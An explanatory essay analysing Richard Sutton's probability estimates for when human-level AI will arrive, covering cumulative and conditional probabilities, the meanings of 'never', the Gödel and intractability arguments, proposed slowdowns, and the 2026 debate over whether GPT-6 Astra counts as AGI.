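# AI researchers' probability estimates of when human-level AI will arrive, and the chance that it never does

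## Sutton's estimate and how to read it

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence as capable as people across the range of what people can do. AI researchers disagree about when, or whether, it will arrive. Some name a single year, and some decline to guess. Others give a timeline estimate, which is the probability that human-level AI will exist by one or more given dates. A few of these estimates also include a chance of never, which is the probability that nobody ever builds it. A timeline estimate tells a reader more than a single date does, provided the reader knows what event the figures refer to and what sort of judgement produced them.

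Richard Sutton has estimated a 25% chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2030, a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2040, and a 10% chance that it never will. Sutton is a professor of computer science at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. He and Andrew Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on reinforcement learning.

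### The slides of January 2015

The three figures come from Sutton's talk "Creating Human-level AI: How and When?", given in San Juan, Puerto Rico, at a conference held from 2 to 5 January 2015. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. According to the programme in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), he spoke on the morning of Saturday 3 January. His was one of four overview talks; the others dealt with law, economics and the long-term future of AI. The next morning he sat on a panel with the same title, which the organisers had asked to discuss whether human-level AI will happen and, if so, when. The organisers kept the press out and barred participants from sharing one another's statements without permission, but most speakers posted their own talks afterwards, according to the institute's *AI conference* (2015).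 Sutton's posted version consists of headings and bullet points and doesn't include anything he added aloud.

In *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton presented a table of milestones in the history of life, from the Big Bang to the computer, with a question mark for the date of artificial intelligence. He then asked when someone will first create human-level AI. He said that no one knows, but offered an "educated guess about the probability distribution" and gave the three figures. Below them he added that there is a significant chance of it within the expected lifetimes of everyone present, and that they should therefore take the possibility into account in their career plans.

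The slides then show two copies of a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, with a note that the computing power $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months. Cheaper computation was evidently part of why Sutton found these dates plausible. But the slides contain no calculation that derives 25% or 50% from the chart, and he did not claim to have made one. These are round numbers from an experienced researcher, and "educated guess" seems an accurate label for them.

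Sutton's estimate is of when people will understand the principles of intelligence "well enough to design and create beings as intelligent as ourselves". This requires understanding as well as equal intelligence, so a machine that matched people at everything would arguably not qualify if its makers had little idea why it worked. Sutton also borrowed a definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He added that intelligence is a matter of degree and lies in the eye of the beholder, but a forecast needs a yes or no on a given date. Two people could therefore accept every figure on the slide and still disagree in 2040 about whether the event had happened.

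Earlier in the talk, Sutton said that human-level AI is possible. He wrote that its eventual arrival is not inevitable, because humanity might destroy itself first, but rated it "Very probably, say 90%", chiefly because of the economic incentives. This 90% and the 10% for never on the later slide add up to 100%, so he was presumably stating the same judgement twice. The 10% therefore does not reflect doubt that machines could in principle match people.

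### What the three figures mean

The figures for 2030 and 2040 are cumulative probabilities. A cumulative probability is the probability that the event has happened by a given date, so it takes in every earlier date as well. Sutton's 50% by 2040 already contains his 25% by 2030. A reader who adds 25, 50 and 10, gets 85, and wonders where the other 15 went has misread the estimate. The way to find the share that belongs to each period is to subtract:

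| When human-level AI first arrives | Probability | Cumulative probability at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 25% | 25% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 50 − 25 = 25% | 50% |
| After 2040 | 90 − 50 = 40% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | |

The table takes "by 2030" to mean by the end of that year. Sutton did not specify, but with numbers this round it hardly matters. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that human-level AI arrives by year *t*, then *F*(2030) = 0.25 and *F*(2040) = 0.50. As *t* increases without limit, *F*(*t*) approaches 0.90. It would approach 1 if human-level AI were certain to arrive eventually.

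The largest share in the table, 40%, is for a single period that includes both 2041 and 2400. Because Sutton did not divide this period further, his estimate implies only that the chance of human-level AI by 2060 is between 50% and 90%.

The median year is 2040, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. If Sutton took his own numbers seriously, he would have been equally willing to bet for or against arrival by then. The median is not a predicted date, and 2040 is not an especially likely year on these figures, since the 25 percentage points for 2031 to 2040 average 2.5 points a year. The median is also not an average date, which can't be calculated here because "never" has no date.

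A forecaster whose median is well in the future can also think the event might happen soon. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. Ord means AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress, so the event differs from Sutton's. He cannot rule out that it will arrive within nine months, though he thinks that less likely. The two views are consistent because a median of 2038 means a 50% chance of arrival by then, and some of that probability can fall very early.

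Sutton's slide gave one chance in four that human-level AI would arrive within 15 years, and an even chance that it would take longer than 25 years or never arrive. If he had written only "2040", a listener in San Juan might have concluded that there were 25 years to prepare. The career advice depends on this spread of probabilities. Someone who started work in 2015 could expect still to be working in 2040, so on Sutton's figures the odds were about even that human-level AI would arrive during that person's career. That is reason enough to plan for it, even if 2040 turned out to be a poor guess.

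One more distinction matters for comparing estimates. A conditional estimate is a probability or a date that holds only on some assumption, such as "if human-level AI ever arrives". To turn Sutton's figures into estimates of that kind, one divides them by the 90% he gave to its arriving at all:

- by 2030, if it ever arrives: 0.25 / 0.90 ≈ 28%
- by 2040, if it ever arrives: 0.50 / 0.90 ≈ 56%

The conditional median therefore falls somewhat before 2040, although Sutton's opinion has not changed. Two researchers who both say "50% by 2040" may disagree if one means "assuming human-level AI ever arrives" and the other does not.

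Sutton's 90% probably already allows for the chance that humanity destroys itself first, though his wording leaves room for confusion. On the slide with the 90%, he first mentioned self-destruction and then wrote that, if that does not happen, the incentives will push towards human-level AI. If the 90% were conditional on humanity's survival, the overall chance would be lower. With a 5% risk of self-destruction beforehand, for example, it would be 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. That would leave about 14% for never, but he wrote 10%.

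### The same odds in 2025, and his remarks since

In March 2025, shortly after the Turing Award announcement, Sutton gave an interview to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news outlet. The resulting article, *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, reports that he put the chance that someone creates human-like intelligence at one in four by 2030 and 50/50 by 2040, as computing power becomes cheaper. These are exactly the odds he gave in January 2015, although ten years without human-level AI would ordinarily change them. The article gives no probability that it will never arrive. It also gives the odds in the reporter's words, once for "human-like intelligence" and once for something resembling artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term Sutton dislikes. BetaKit defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities across a wide range of tasks.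 It is hard to tell from the article whether Sutton made a new estimate and reached the same odds or repeated his old ones.

Sutton's odds do not depend on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of human text. He told BetaKit that he did not think they lead to "full intelligence". He prefers the Alberta Plan, a 12-step research programme that he wrote with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. He explained his doubts at more length that September in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation. In his view, it has no goal in the outside world, so nothing in ordinary use establishes whether a reply was right, and without that signal it cannot keep learning after training.

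Patel proposed that a language model might still be the natural starting point, and that developers could then add learning from experience. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have acquired the goal of solving problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to computation than to finding out how the world behaves. He granted that starting with human knowledge need not do harm in principle, but said that historically it always had. Researchers became attached to that approach, he said, and more scalable methods overtook them, though he admitted that he was speculating about the cause.

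The dispute affects how to read Sutton's 25% estimate for 2030. A researcher who expects language models to develop into human-level AI will see rapid progress in them as a reason to raise the odds for 2030. Sutton would give that progress much less weight, because he thinks most of the problem lies outside language models. If he is wrong about that, his estimate is probably too low, at least for anyone who does not require, as he does, that the builders understand what they have built.

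Sutton has since spoken more firmly about whether human-level AI will arrive. In 2015 he answered "inevitably?" with a no. Ten years later, in a keynote in Edmonton, he called the development of human-like intelligence "inevitable", according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He told Patel it seemed sure to him that researchers would eventually work out how intelligence functions. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) called AI the "inevitable" next big step in the development of the universe. Taken literally, "inevitable" rules out the possibility that human-level AI never arrives, so he may have dropped the 10% chance he gave it. More likely, perhaps, he uses the word loosely, since it appears in appeals to greet AI with courage and pride, where an exception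 for catastrophe would hardly come up. Either way, the 10% dates from 2015, and quoting it as his present opinion would be a guess.

Sutton's other remarks on timing are vaguer than his odds and often concern superintelligence rather than human-level AI. In the abstract of *The Future of AI*, a 2016 lecture at the University of British Columbia, he wrote that artificial superintelligences were not imminent but "may well occur within our lifetimes", and he called his perspective "undoubtedly biased" by 38 years in the field. At a lecture in Singapore in June 2025, he suggested that super-intelligent agents would take several decades, according to a paraphrase in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). Although that sounds slower than an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, it is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because superintelligence is a higher bar and the wording is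 the university's.

In 2023 Sutton and the games programmer John Carmack announced that they would work towards a "genuine AI prototype by 2030", as reported in Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023). This target doesn't imply that Sutton expects human-level AI by 2030, because people can reasonably pursue a goal they give a one in four chance, and a prototype may fall well short of human level.

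By 2026 Sutton was promoting the OaK architecture, a design in which an agent sets its own sub-problems and keeps learning throughout its life. In a lecture at MIT that May, he conceded that "we don't have it yet" but maintained that it was possible, according to *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) in The Tech, the student newspaper. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Javed, he called the goal "within reach" and put language models at 20% or a quarter of intelligence.

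In that interview, Javed also estimated that, given the right algorithms, a trillion-parameter model could run on 20 watts in five to ten years. This is a hardware estimate, not a new timeline for human-level AI. Sutton supported it by noting that computing power grows about a hundredfold in ten years if it doubles every 18 months. When an interviewer asked what would follow if everything went right, he answered that they would have "sort of true intelligence", but he put no probability on everything going right. His hosts were venture capitalists who had talked with him about investment that same day, a setting that encourages optimism. The odds he gave BetaKit in March 2025 appear to be his most recent probability estimate.

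## What "never" can mean

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that human-level AI never arrives could be allowing for several different possibilities. It may be impossible for a machine to match people, or people may die out or turn against the project before they build one that can. Some people say "never" when they mean "not this century", and others expect the argument over what counts as human-level to go on forever. Evidence about one of these possibilities may be irrelevant to the others. For example, a breakthrough in chip design has little to do with the risk of nuclear war. An estimate of the chance of "never" is therefore hard to interpret or dispute unless readers know which possibilities it includes.

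### Six outcomes, with a test case for each

The cases below are invented. The last column considers whether a forecaster who had said "never" would have been right.

| Outcome | Hypothetical case | Was "never" right? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | Human thought depends on a process that no artificial device can reproduce, whatever its size or materials. | Yes, and it was true before anyone tried |
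| Possible, but beyond human means | A program as intelligent as a person could exist, but finding it would take more computation than humanity can ever carry out. | Yes |
| A catastrophe comes first | A pandemic kills everyone in 2060, when a laboratory is ten years from success. | Yes |
| People give it up or ban it for good | Every government outlaws the research in 2050, and the ban holds for as long as there are people. | Yes, though no one is ever in a position to confirm it |
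| It arrives after the cut-off date, the last date that the question asks about | A survey asks about arrival by 2100. A laboratory succeeds in 2103. | No, although "not by 2100" was right |
| People never agree that it has happened | By 2045 machines do nearly all paid work. Half the experts call this human-level AI, and half insist that the machines understand nothing. | It depends on whose definition the forecaster meant |

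A pandemic or a ban makes "never" true only if nobody builds human-level AI afterward. If a few thousand people survive the pandemic and their descendants build human-level AI in the year 3000, "never" was wrong. The same is true if a later generation repeals the ban and builds it. The catastrophe must also happen before human-level AI arrives. If people build human-level AI and it then destroys them, it has still arrived, so someone who fears that outcome can consistently put the chance of "never" at zero.

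Human-level AI might never arrive because it is impossible or because it is too difficult. Every attempt would fail in either case, so the failures alone would not show which explanation was right. A better method might make the project feasible if it only required too many resources, but no method would help if machines, by their nature, could not think as people do.

### Sutton's argument, premise by premise

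Sutton gave reasons for his answer in 2015, so a reader can work out roughly which of these outcomes his 10% contains. His bullet points amount to the following argument:

1. People are biological machines.
2. If so, people will eventually reverse-engineer themselves and understand how they work.
3. Once they understand that, they can improve on the design.
4. Strong economic incentives push towards human-level AI and beyond.
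5. People are unlikely to resist those incentives, or to succeed in forbidding or controlling the technology.
6. Human-level AI will therefore very probably arrive, unless humanity destroys itself first.

He did not defend the opening premise. He wrote it as an "if" on the slide, and at the bottom he answered the question of whether human-level AI is possible with a plain "Yes". Many scientists would accept the premise without argument, but someone who believes that thought has a non-mechanical element would reject it.

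A mechanism can be entirely physical and still be too complicated for anyone to reverse-engineer. Sutton's "eventually" sets no time limit, which helps his argument because the work needs to succeed only once, at any point in the future. But without a time limit, this part of the argument doesn't support 2030 or 2040 in particular.

His case for improvement is stronger. Evolution works through small changes, each of which has to leave a creature that survives, so it can get stuck at a design that no small change would make better. Engineers can abandon such a design and start again. They can also use materials unavailable to evolution and test ideas much faster. He asked how there could *not* be something to improve. But a copy that worked as well as the original would be enough for human-level AI.

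Sutton described the economic incentives as "multi-incremental", presumably meaning that each small advance pays for itself. If so, nobody has to finance all the work toward human-level AI in advance. But advances might stop paying for themselves before AI reaches that level, if companies find that a collection of tools, each well short of a person's full range of abilities, earns nearly all the available money. Sutton would probably answer that some valuable work will always remain for a more capable machine, and the size of people's wages is some evidence for that.

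He thought prohibition was unlikely to work because there is "too much value" at stake and too many independent actors. The number of actors matters because any one of them can break a ban.

The 90% answers the question of whether AI will inevitably happen *if* it is possible, so it leaves out any doubt about whether it is possible. On the later slide he gave 10% for never, without that condition. If he had thought there was, say, a 5% chance that human-level AI is impossible, his overall figure for never would have been 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or about 15%, so he evidently gave impossibility little or no weight.

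That leaves catastrophe and successful resistance. Most of the 10% is probably for catastrophe, because self-destruction is the only exception Sutton named outright and he called resistance unlikely. But he didn't divide up the figure, and resistance could be unlikely and still account for three or four of the ten points. Either way, the 10% is mainly a guess about whether humanity will survive long enough, and much of it would disappear in a survey that told him to assume no major disruption to science.

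### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Other people do think that machines cannot match human thought, and some claim to have proved it. Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches engineering science at the University of Toronto, sorts such claims about language models in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). He separates the claim that no computer could do what people do with language from several weaker ones: that it would take a computer too long, that a computer could not learn it from a feasible amount of data, or that language models lack the capacity to represent it. He also distinguishes the view that human language is not a computational process at all.

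The best-known argument that no computer could match human intelligence relies on a theorem in mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher John Lucas presented the argument in Oxford in 1959 in his paper "Minds, Machines and Gödel", and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules for deriving theorems, precise enough for a computer to list every theorem. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any formal system *F* that can handle basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* about whole numbers that is true exactly when *F* has no proof of it. If *F* is consistent, it has no proof of *G*, so *G* is true. Every consistent system of this kind therefore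 leaves at least one true statement about whole numbers unproved.

Lucas and Penrose turned this into an argument about minds, which in outline goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some computer program could prove everything that a human mathematician can prove.
2. The statements that the program can prove are the theorems of some formal system *F*.
3. If *F* is consistent, the program cannot prove *G*.
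4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore do something that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Nothing here depends on which program it was, so no program could match the mathematician.

Most scholars reject the argument, and they usually object to the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and a computer can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent, and *F* is a complete description of her own mathematical ability. Nobody has written such a description, and it would be so large that she could hardly check it for contradictions. It may also be inconsistent, since people make mathematical mistakes and hold conflicting beliefs.

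A defender can say that mathematicians' mistakes are slips, which they correct, and that their considered judgements are consistent. That may be so, but then they should be compared with a program that also corrects its slips, and the mathematician is still confident of her own consistency without having proved it.

Critics often make the same point with the sentence "John Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody would conclude that he was less intelligent, so the inability to assert such a sentence seems a poor measure of intelligence.

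People may also have Gödel's limitation. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness results to large language models, accepts that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if it too amounts to a finite formal system. Lucas and Penrose deny that it does, so this reply alone doesn't refute them. But they need an independent reason to think that people are not such systems, because the theorem doesn't supply one.

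Even if the argument were sound, it would rule out only a digital computer that matched people at all of mathematics, not every artificial mind. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that human thought may be a kind of computation that an ordinary computer cannot carry out. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the brain uses quantum effects. If that were right, engineers might one day build a device that used the same effects, and people would still be biological machines in Sutton's sense. A digital computer that could not match people in a few areas of mathematics might also be as good as any person at chemistry, law and running a company. Whether it counted as human-level would depend on how strictly one read "across the range of what people can do".

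*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a more recent theorem in the same tradition. It calls a system accurate if it makes no false claims, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It proves that a system with both properties cannot be a human-level reasoner, meaning one that can solve any problem for which a person can provide a provably correct solution. The theorem rules out only the combination of all three properties, though it is easy to mistake for a proof that human-level AI is impossible. The proof takes its technique from Gödel and from Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will halt, and applies it to practical tasks such as checking software.

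The assumption of trust fills the gap in Lucas's fourth step. People who assume the system is accurate can use that as a premise to prove things that the system itself cannot claim without error. The theorem excludes a machine that is accurate, trusted and human-level all at once. A machine that was sometimes wrong, as people are, could still be human-level, and so could an accurate one that nobody had decided to trust.

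### The argument from intractability

In a newer argument, Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five co-authors accept that human thought is computation but argue that people will not manage to recreate it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), they claimed to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the effort of solving it grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of time or computing power is enough. If the effort doubled with every added bit of input, for example, a 20-bit problem would take about a million steps and a 100-bit problem about 10³⁰. Faster machines would help little. If computing power doubled every 18 months, as Sutton assumed, the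 largest problem they could solve in a given time would grow by only one bit with each doubling.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Her data, which contain no errors or bias, pair situations with things a person might do in them. She can draw as many pairs as she has time for and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that a suitable program exists. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find one that fits within a given amount of memory.

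They set the bar for success very low. Let *B* be the set of all behaviours available, and let *B*(*s*) be the ones that people might show in situation *s*. A program *A* counts as human-like if, for a randomly drawn situation,

Pr[ *A*(*s*) is in *B*(*s*) ] ≥ |*B*(*s*)| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better than that. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as the length *n* of the situations grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, but her chance of finding one must meet the same kind of limit.

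To show that this is still too hard, van Rooij and colleagues connect it with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver draws examples, each consisting of a string of bits and a single-bit answer. The solver knows in advance that either some small, efficient program predicts the answer every time, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true, and the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable.

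Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method for AI-by-Learning. She could feed it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the program it produced on fresh examples. She would repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, she would know that a perfect predictor existed. Otherwise, she would know that there was none. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

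Hirahara's result and others like it depend on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Most computer scientists believe this, although no one has proved it.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. They call it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades or so will be anything like a human mind, and describe present systems as "decoys". They know that this seems to clash with how capable those systems are. Their answer is that a system can do well in simple situations or on loose tests and still go wrong in a vast number of other cases. Anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like, they write, is not testing it critically enough. That answer protects the theorem rather too well, because any success can then count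 as a sign of poor testing.

#### The criticism of the proof

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof has a gap. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper, has since published this criticism. The original paper introduces Dr. Ingenia's task with data that record human behaviour, but its proof lets the data follow any pattern, provided that a computer can generate examples of it efficiently. A learning method could therefore work well on human behaviour and fail on the artificial examples of Perfect-vs-Chance. In that case, Dr. Ingenia's procedure would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

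Human behaviour is full of structure. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves. Natural images have regularities too. A learner can exploit such patterns if it has a suitable inductive bias, which is a built-in tendency to favour some kinds of pattern over others. No bias suits every possible pattern, but a good one can make a particular problem manageable.

Guerzhoy supports the point by showing that the proof, if valid, would also make it intractable to learn tasks that programs have already learned. The mathematics is unchanged if human-like behaviour is replaced with recognising the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that programs have classified well since 2012. The same reasoning would even make it intractable to learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a puzzle hard because it belongs to a class that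 contains hard puzzles.

The difficulty of Dr. Ingenia's task doesn't set a minimum for the difficulty of the real one. The original authors might say that it does, because they only made her task easier. Guerzhoy agrees that they simplified it in some ways, such as by giving her perfect data. But they also required her method to cope with any pattern at all, which may well make her task harder than the real one.

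To repair the proof, somebody would need a precise mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would then have to show that no learner's inductive bias could suit it. Alternatively, they could try to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow step-by-step procedures, and the results of some procedures are practically impossible to predict from examples. But people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down, and without it the problem may be hard for an uninteresting reason, like predicting messages in a secret code without the key. Guerzhoy leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable, which seems right given what the two papers establish.

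In his 2026 paper, he adds an argument from evolution. A physical process has already produced creatures with human-level language. If no physical process can do that in a feasible amount of time, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such a fluke. It would be simpler to give up the claim that no feasible process can produce minds.

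Evolution is a good argument against the sweeping claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable, but a weaker one against the theorem itself, because evolution didn't work from recorded human behaviour.

That difference also limits what the theorem would show if the proof were sound. It would rule out only one route to human-level AI, which is learning to imitate people from samples of their behaviour. This would be a serious problem for companies that train models on human text. But someone who reverse-engineered the brain, as Sutton expected, would have far more to go on than samples of behaviour. In his own research programme, machines learn from the results of their actions rather than from human examples. A machine can also be as capable as people without acting like them. The best chess programs beat every grandmaster partly because they find moves that a grandmaster would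 not.

van Rooij and colleagues would probably object that such routes are no easier, since they believe that there is no way to automate the creation of minds. But their theorem does not cover those routes, so on this point they are offering an opinion. A forecaster who trusted the proof completely should give less weight to early arrival by way of language models. How much to add to "never" would depend on how promising the other routes seemed, and for Sutton they were the promising ones all along.

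### Delay and permanent renunciation

People could decide not to build human-level AI even if they were able to. In September 2026, some of the people in charge of building it asked to slow the work down. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed about the need to pace the frontier. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, safety concerns also led OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

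None of this means giving up on human-level AI. A company that withholds one model can release another, and pacing the work implies continuing it. If these efforts succeed, they should move some probability from the next few years to later ones. A forecaster might reasonably lower an estimate for 2030 because of them without changing the chance that human-level AI never arrives.

A slowdown in AI development could still indirectly raise or lower the chance that human-level AI never arrives. It might lower that chance by preventing a disaster caused by AI systems that are dangerous but not yet human-level. But it would also leave more time for a war or pandemic to happen first.

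Renunciation counts as "never" only if it is permanent. Suppose every government agreed to a ban that had a 1% chance of collapsing each year. It would have about a 37% chance of surviving for a century (0.99¹⁰⁰), but less than a 1% chance of surviving for five centuries (0.99⁵⁰⁰). A permanent ban needs a risk of collapse that keeps falling. That could happen if, for instance, later generations came to find the idea of such machines repugnant, or a world government became very good at enforcement. Both are possible, but a treaty signed in a period of alarm would not be enough to bring either about.

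Whether a ban could work also depends on the number of actors, and the evidence on that has become more mixed since Sutton's talk. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Few organisations could assemble that many, and inspectors could hardly miss them, so a ban on the largest projects looks more enforceable than Sutton's remark about independent actors suggests. But the same article describes cheaper models from several Chinese and American companies that perform fairly close to the leaders. If the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling, a ban would have to cover more and more people, and Sutton's pessimism about prohibition looks right for the long run.

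### When people cannot agree that it has arrived

The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 also showed how a forecast could go unresolved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced "Welcome to the AGI era" at a press briefing, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. He said people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

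Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was less cautious and declared that AGI had arrived. Tom's Hardware points out that he had already said so in March. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he gave no definition or further evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate. He also argued that Astra does not meet the conventional definitions, since good results in areas such as programming do not establish general ability.

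If Huang is right, the chance that AGI never arrives is already zero, whereas if Marcus is right, it is the same as it was before September. Both had access to the same published test results, which were open to more than one reading. In ARC-AGI-3, a program has to work out the rules and the goal of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the standard set-up lets a model keep notes that it has chosen to write, while the other also preserves its internal reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, called the result meaningful progress but, Live Science reports, added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

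Further analysis left analysts divided over whether Astra is AGI. Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester classified it as an early form of competent AGI, arguing that it can learn, collaborate and build tools. According to Diario TI, they admit that the learning lasts only for a single session and that the collaboration is still unreliable. The AGI Society reviewed the published evidence and concluded that it does not yet justify the claim. Its review distinguished abilities that Astra lacks from abilities that nobody has tested.

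Even a written definition of AGI leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Applying that definition requires deciding which work is economically valuable, how much of it counts as "most", and how much supervision a highly autonomous system may need. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating work that takes several steps. Neither score measures the share of economically valuable work that Astra can do. Both look low for a system that outperforms people at most work, but that judgment also depends on how people would score on the same tasks, and the definition does not specify which tests to use.

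One remedy is to agree on a specific test beforehand. In September 2025, Altman asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future model would count as AGI if it solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could explain how and why it had done so. Deutsch agreed that it would. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says that if GPT-8 were to solve quantum gravity* raises the objection that such a model might be poor at much else. The test is also too hard in one respect. No human has passed it, so a machine could do everything that ordinary people do and still fail.

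The same article mentions an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that tied AGI to the ability to generate up to $100 billion in profit. Accountants could probably check whether a company had met that criterion, but it measures commercial success, and a company might meet it with a very good but narrow product. A test that everyone can apply tends to measure something other than human-level intelligence, so a forecaster who wants a clear answer has to accept a less relevant test.

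Some people believe that human language is not a computational process at all, a view that Guerzhoy sets apart from the others. They could watch a machine pass every test and still say that it only imitates thought. When they say "never", they are applying their definition of intelligence rather than predicting what machines will be able to do, so no future performance could prove them wrong.

Sutton's definition raises a different difficulty because it requires the builders to understand what they have built. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote at Astra's launch that AI is "grown, more than designed". Tom's Hardware reports that, according to him, development often surprises the developers and the results are becoming harder to interpret. Suppose a successor to Astra matched people at everything, and Huang and Marcus both said so. Sutton's "never" would still come true if nobody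 ever understood why the successor worked.

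## The arithmetic of an estimate that includes "never"

Suppose a forecaster has settled what would count as human-level AI and which outcomes "never" includes. The rest is arithmetic. Let *T* be the date on which human-level AI first arrives, so that the cumulative probability *F*(*t*) is the chance that *T* is no later than *t*. The chance of never is the part of the probability that *F* does not reach, however far ahead one looks:

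chance of never = 1 − lim *F*(*t*), as *t* goes to infinity

Unlike an ordinary forecast, an estimate that includes a chance of "never", such as Sutton's 10%, has no average arrival date. If the forecaster learns nothing else, that chance rises with each year in which human-level AI could have arrived but didn't.

### Why there can be a median but no average

Mathematicians handle "never" by allowing *T* to be infinite. *Generating Functions*, a chapter of University of Auckland lecture notes, calls such a quantity "defective", or improper, meaning that the probabilities of all the finite dates add up to less than 1. *On discrete-time arrival processes and related random motions* (D'Onofrio, Michelitsch and colleagues, 2024) assigns the missing probability to infinity.

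The lecture notes illustrate this with a random walk, in which someone steps left or right by chance and may never reach a given spot. A casino version happens to have Sutton's 10%. Suppose a gambler with unlimited credit bets a dollar at a time on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red, and goes home as soon as she is a dollar ahead. Let *h* be the chance that she ever goes home. She wins the first spin with probability 18/38. If she loses it, she has to gain a dollar twice over, which has probability *h*². So

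*h* = 18/38 + (20/38) *h*²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.9, and the smaller one is correct because the wheel favours the casino. She therefore has a 10% chance of playing forever.

Her chance of going home after one spin is 47%, and her chance of going home within three is 59%, so her median stay is three spins. Her average stay is infinite, because an average is the sum of each possible length times its probability, and she has a 10% chance of staying forever.

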